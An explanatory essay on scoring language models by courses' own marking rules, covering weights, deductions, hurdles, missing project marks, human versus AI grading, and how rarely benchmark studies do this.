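In a hypothetical course, assignments count for 10% of the grade, an exam for 60% and a project for 30%. The exam has four-option questions and deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer. A benchmark contains equal numbers of assignment and exam questions from the course. Two models answer every question. The weaker one gets 80% of the assignment questions and 60% of the exam questions right, and the stronger one gets 98% and 97%.

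| Rule | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled score | 70% | 97.5% |
| Course weights, no deduction | 44 of 70 points | 68 of 70 points |
| Course weights and deduction | 36 of 70 points | 67.4 of 70 points |
| Whole course, with any project score | 36% to 66% | 67.4% to 97.4% |

The weaker model earns 8 points from the assignments. Its exam score after the deduction is 60 − 40/3 = 46.7%, which is worth 28 points. A study that used only the pooled score, with a pass mark of 70%, would count this model as passing, but the model could get at most 66% in the course, even with a perfect project.

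With a pass mark of 50%, the weaker model needs 14 of the 30 project points, while the stronger model passes without handing in a project. If the course makes the project a hurdle and requires half marks on it, both models need 15 points. The weaker model then needs one more point than before, and the stronger model's pass, which was certain, now depends on its project mark.

A student who does the assignments and project at home with the stronger model gets 9.8 points for the assignments and, if the project earns 80%, another 24. The student then needs 16.2 of the 60 points on the supervised exam to reach a total of 50. Knowing 27% of the answers and leaving the rest blank would be enough.

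### What higher accuracy does to each error

The next table keeps the same course but varies the model's accuracy. In every row, the model makes mistakes twice as often in the exam as in the assignments. The baseline is the pooled score applied to the 70 points that the benchmark covers.

| Assignments / exam | Points implied by pooled score | Effect of weights | Effect of deduction | Points before project | Possible project points |
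|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 60% | 49.0 | −5.0 | −8.0 | 36.0 | 0 to 30 |
| 90% / 80% | 59.5 | −2.5 | −4.0 | 53.0 | 0 to 30 |
| 95% / 90% | 64.8 | −1.3 | −2.0 | 61.5 | 0 to 30 |
| 99% / 98% | 69.0 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 68.3 | 0 to 30 |

Halving the mistakes halves both effects, but the uncertainty about the project stays the same.

The model's error rate limits the combined effect of weights and deductions. Suppose the error rate is at most e on every tested component, and a wrong answer loses L points. The pooled score can't be above 1, and the average after deductions can't be below 1 − (1 + L)e, whatever the weights. The two can therefore differ by at most (1 + L)e. With L = 1/3, this is 4 percentage points for a model that gets at least 97% right on each component, but almost 27 points for one that gets 80%. Current models score at both levels, depending on the exam, so researchers still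 need to account for the scoring rules on some exams.

Sampling error is also smaller for the stronger model. If the benchmark has 100 questions of each type and they are a random sample, the 95% interval is about ±8 points around the weaker model's 36 and about ±3 points around the stronger model's 67.4. Including this uncertainty widens the weaker model's range for the whole course from 36–66% to about 28–74%.

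Some exams have scoring rules that a fixed deduction can't describe. In one part of the Vietnamese exam, each question asks candidates to judge four statements as true or false. They get 0.10 points for one correct judgement, 0.25 for two, 0.50 for three and 1 for all four. On the 2026 biology exam, the model Qwen3.5-27B judged 11 of the 16 statements correctly and earned 1.75 of the 4 points. A fixed pattern of answers, chosen without reading the exam, also got 11 right but earned 2.35 points, because by chance it got all four statements right in two of the questions.

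Even under this scheme, the gap closes as accuracy nears 100%, because each misjudged statement loses at most a quarter of a point more than it would under proportional credit. The gap doesn't always shrink as accuracy rises, though. Claude Opus 5 judged 97.3% of the statements correctly and lost 0.024 points per question compared with proportional credit, while GPT-5.5 judged 96.7% correctly and lost 0.020. Both earned 97% of the marks across the exams.

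### Preparing the questions

To score a course by its own rules, researchers first need the rubric for one particular year: the weights, deductions, pass mark and hurdles, how many attempts students get, and which work they do under supervision. They then need to label each question with its component, topic and marks. Kortemeyer did much of this in 2023 by scoring each part of the physics course according to its role there. The labs belonged to a separate course, so no lab mark was missing.

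Labels are also useful within a component. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that on the final exam of the control course at Illinois, ChatGPT scored 97.4% on the auto-graded part and 86.5% on the written part. A benchmark with only auto-graded questions would have overestimated ChatGPT's score on that exam.

If the course deducts marks for wrong answers, the prompt should state the deduction and let the model leave questions blank. Researchers should also collect answers without the rule, because the instructions can change the model's answers, as they seem to have done for GPT-4 on the Indian entrance exam.

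Graders can decide after the exam which answers to leave out, so that the score doesn't depend on how a model reacts to instructions about skipping questions. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, did this for four small open models on Spain's exam for trainee doctors, which gives three points for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer. For each of eight exams, they sorted a model's answers on the other seven into ten groups by confidence, then used the share of right answers in each group to estimate the chance that a new answer with similar confidence was right. Skipping a question would have helped only if that chance was below 25%, and even the models' least confident answers were right more often than that. Answering every question was therefore the best policy, and the models lost no points by not being told about the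 deduction.

A study of vulnerability must also specify how the student uses the model. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) proposes recording the models, the prompts, the budget, the feedback available and the rule for choosing among answers. If students can submit code, read the error messages and ask the model for a correction, researchers should also let the model correct its code using those messages, because a single attempt would underestimate what those students could hand in.

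### Marking and missing parts

Course staff should mark a random sample of the open answers from each component. This lets them check whether an AI marker is too generous and apply requirements that an automatic test misses. At McGill, two teaching assistants checked the models' programs after the automatic grader had run them. Zhang and colleagues took away the top grade if, for example, a program passed every test but used a library function the assignment had forbidden.

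The sample can be fairly small if its only purpose is to estimate the average difference between staff and AI marks. If the differences on single answers have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average difference across 100 answers has a standard error of 3 points. EPFL's staff needed five minutes per answer, so marking 100 answers would take a little over eight hours per course. Halving the standard error would take four times as long.

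Projects need a similar check. For the Toronto assignment, two people marked 40 student projects and settled their disagreements before Hughes and Alexander used the marks to adjust an AI grader. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same projects an average of 25.4 points out of 45 and GPT-5.2 gave them 20.3, although the two models ranked the projects similarly. If the pass mark were 50%, the average project would pass with Claude as the grader and fail with GPT-5.2.

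When a component remains untested, researchers should report a range of possible results. A missing component is easy to overlook when it isn't an exam. In Spain, doctors' ranking for training posts depends 90% on an exam and 10% on their academic record, which a model doesn't have. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues estimated models' ranks from the exam scores and ranks of real candidates, which in effect gives a model the academic record of a typical candidate with the same exam score. That assumption is reasonable, but calculating the rank with the best and worst possible records would give a range.

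Hurdles also need a separate check. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) applied the rules of the Korean medical licensing exam, which requires at least 40% in each session and 60% overall. All five proprietary models passed both the 2022 and the 2023 exam. Some questions were missing from the benchmark, so the paper applied the percentages to the remaining ones.

Researchers who don't know the exact rubric can calculate the score under several plausible ones. In the worked example, the stronger model stays above 96% whether assignments and exam are weighted 50/50 or 10/90, with or without the one-third deduction, so its result on the tested work can safely be reported without knowing the rubric. The weaker model ranges from 50% to 70% under the same rules, so a single figure for it would be misleading.

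### Comparing the score with students' scores

A small difference in marks can considerably change a model's rank among exam candidates. On Vietnam's 2025 history exam, the official scoring rule placed Qwen3.5-27B at the 77th percentile of 481,293 candidates, but proportional credit for the true-or-false questions would have placed it at the 90th.

Researchers can't infer how a model compares with the candidates from how hard the exam is for the model. Nguyen and colleagues ranked 18 exams by the candidates' average marks and by each model's marks, and found no significant correlation between the two rankings for any model. The 2025 mathematics exam was the hardest for the candidates, who averaged 4.78 out of 10, but Qwen3.5-27B got full marks on it.

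A score can look different when compared with other candidates' scores. In the Spanish results, Gemma-3-27B averaged 67.7 points per 100 questions after deductions, which would be an unremarkable mark in many courses. But its score on the 2023 exam would have ranked it about 1,628th in the country, with 43 of the 45 medical specialties still open to it. If a course is graded on a curve, researchers can't calculate a grade without the students' marks.

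### How often benchmark studies do this

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the broadest review of validity in AI benchmarks, found that most studies leave out at least some of these steps. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, 32.4% compared the models with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact matching against a key was the most common scoring method, used in 81.3% of benchmarks, while 13.0% used human ratings.

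By these standards, the EPFL study is better than most. It has confidence intervals for some results, a comparison with students and a large sample of answers marked by staff. Angelika Romanou, who co-wrote it, also worked on the review. Under the review's checklist, researchers should state which aspects a benchmark excludes, as the EPFL paper does. They should also measure the parts of a composite skill separately, which the paper does for question types but not for assignments and exams.

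Human marking has become proportionally rarer since then. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers that introduce or update benchmarks. Between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2026, the share that used human judges fell from 9.8% to 4.7%, while the share that used language models as judges rose from 25.8% to 40.3%. The number of papers more than tripled, so the number with human judges still rose, from about 165 to about 270. A language model assigned these labels, and Wang did not measure their accuracy, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a change this large.

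Neither review reports how many exam-based benchmarks use the exam's own marking rules. Nguyen and colleagues believe that almost all of them keep the questions and discard the marking scheme, though this is their impression of the literature rather than a count.

This may be partly because researchers get little credit for careful scoring. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, cites a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that lists misaligned incentives among nine systemic problems with benchmarks.

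### The cost of better scoring

Running the models is cheap. Claude Opus 4.6 produced its five Toronto projects for $4.75. Grading 40 AI projects three times each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $58.87, or about 50 cents per grading.

Scoring a course more faithfully takes a lot of staff time. The EPFL check took more than 300 hours, and Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, estimate that marking one long exam in a large course takes hundreds of hours. Their results also show why researchers are tempted to leave the marking to AI. On a computer vision exam taken by 570 students, the best AI set-up had an average error of 1.64 points out of 35, while two human graders differed from each other by 2.61.

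However, that set-up was the best of 171, and a short instruction to be a strict grader made others much less accurate. It raised the average error of 14 of the 17 open models to at least 8 points, and three models stopped grading altogether. EPFL also told GPT-4 to grade strictly, evidently without this effect, but the researchers know that only because staff marked a sample.

When staff time is fixed, testing each course more thoroughly means testing fewer courses. EPFL's 300 hours would allow 30 hours for each of ten courses. In each course, staff could mark 200 written answers in about 17 hours and spend the remaining 13 on projects. Ten courses are too few to describe nine degree programmes, so such a study would provide more information about grades but less about the university as a whole.

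A study with no staff time can still record the rubrics, label the questions, apply the deductions and report ranges for missing work. For the EPFL data, much of this would require only a record of where each question came from and how its course awarded marks, without new answers from the models.
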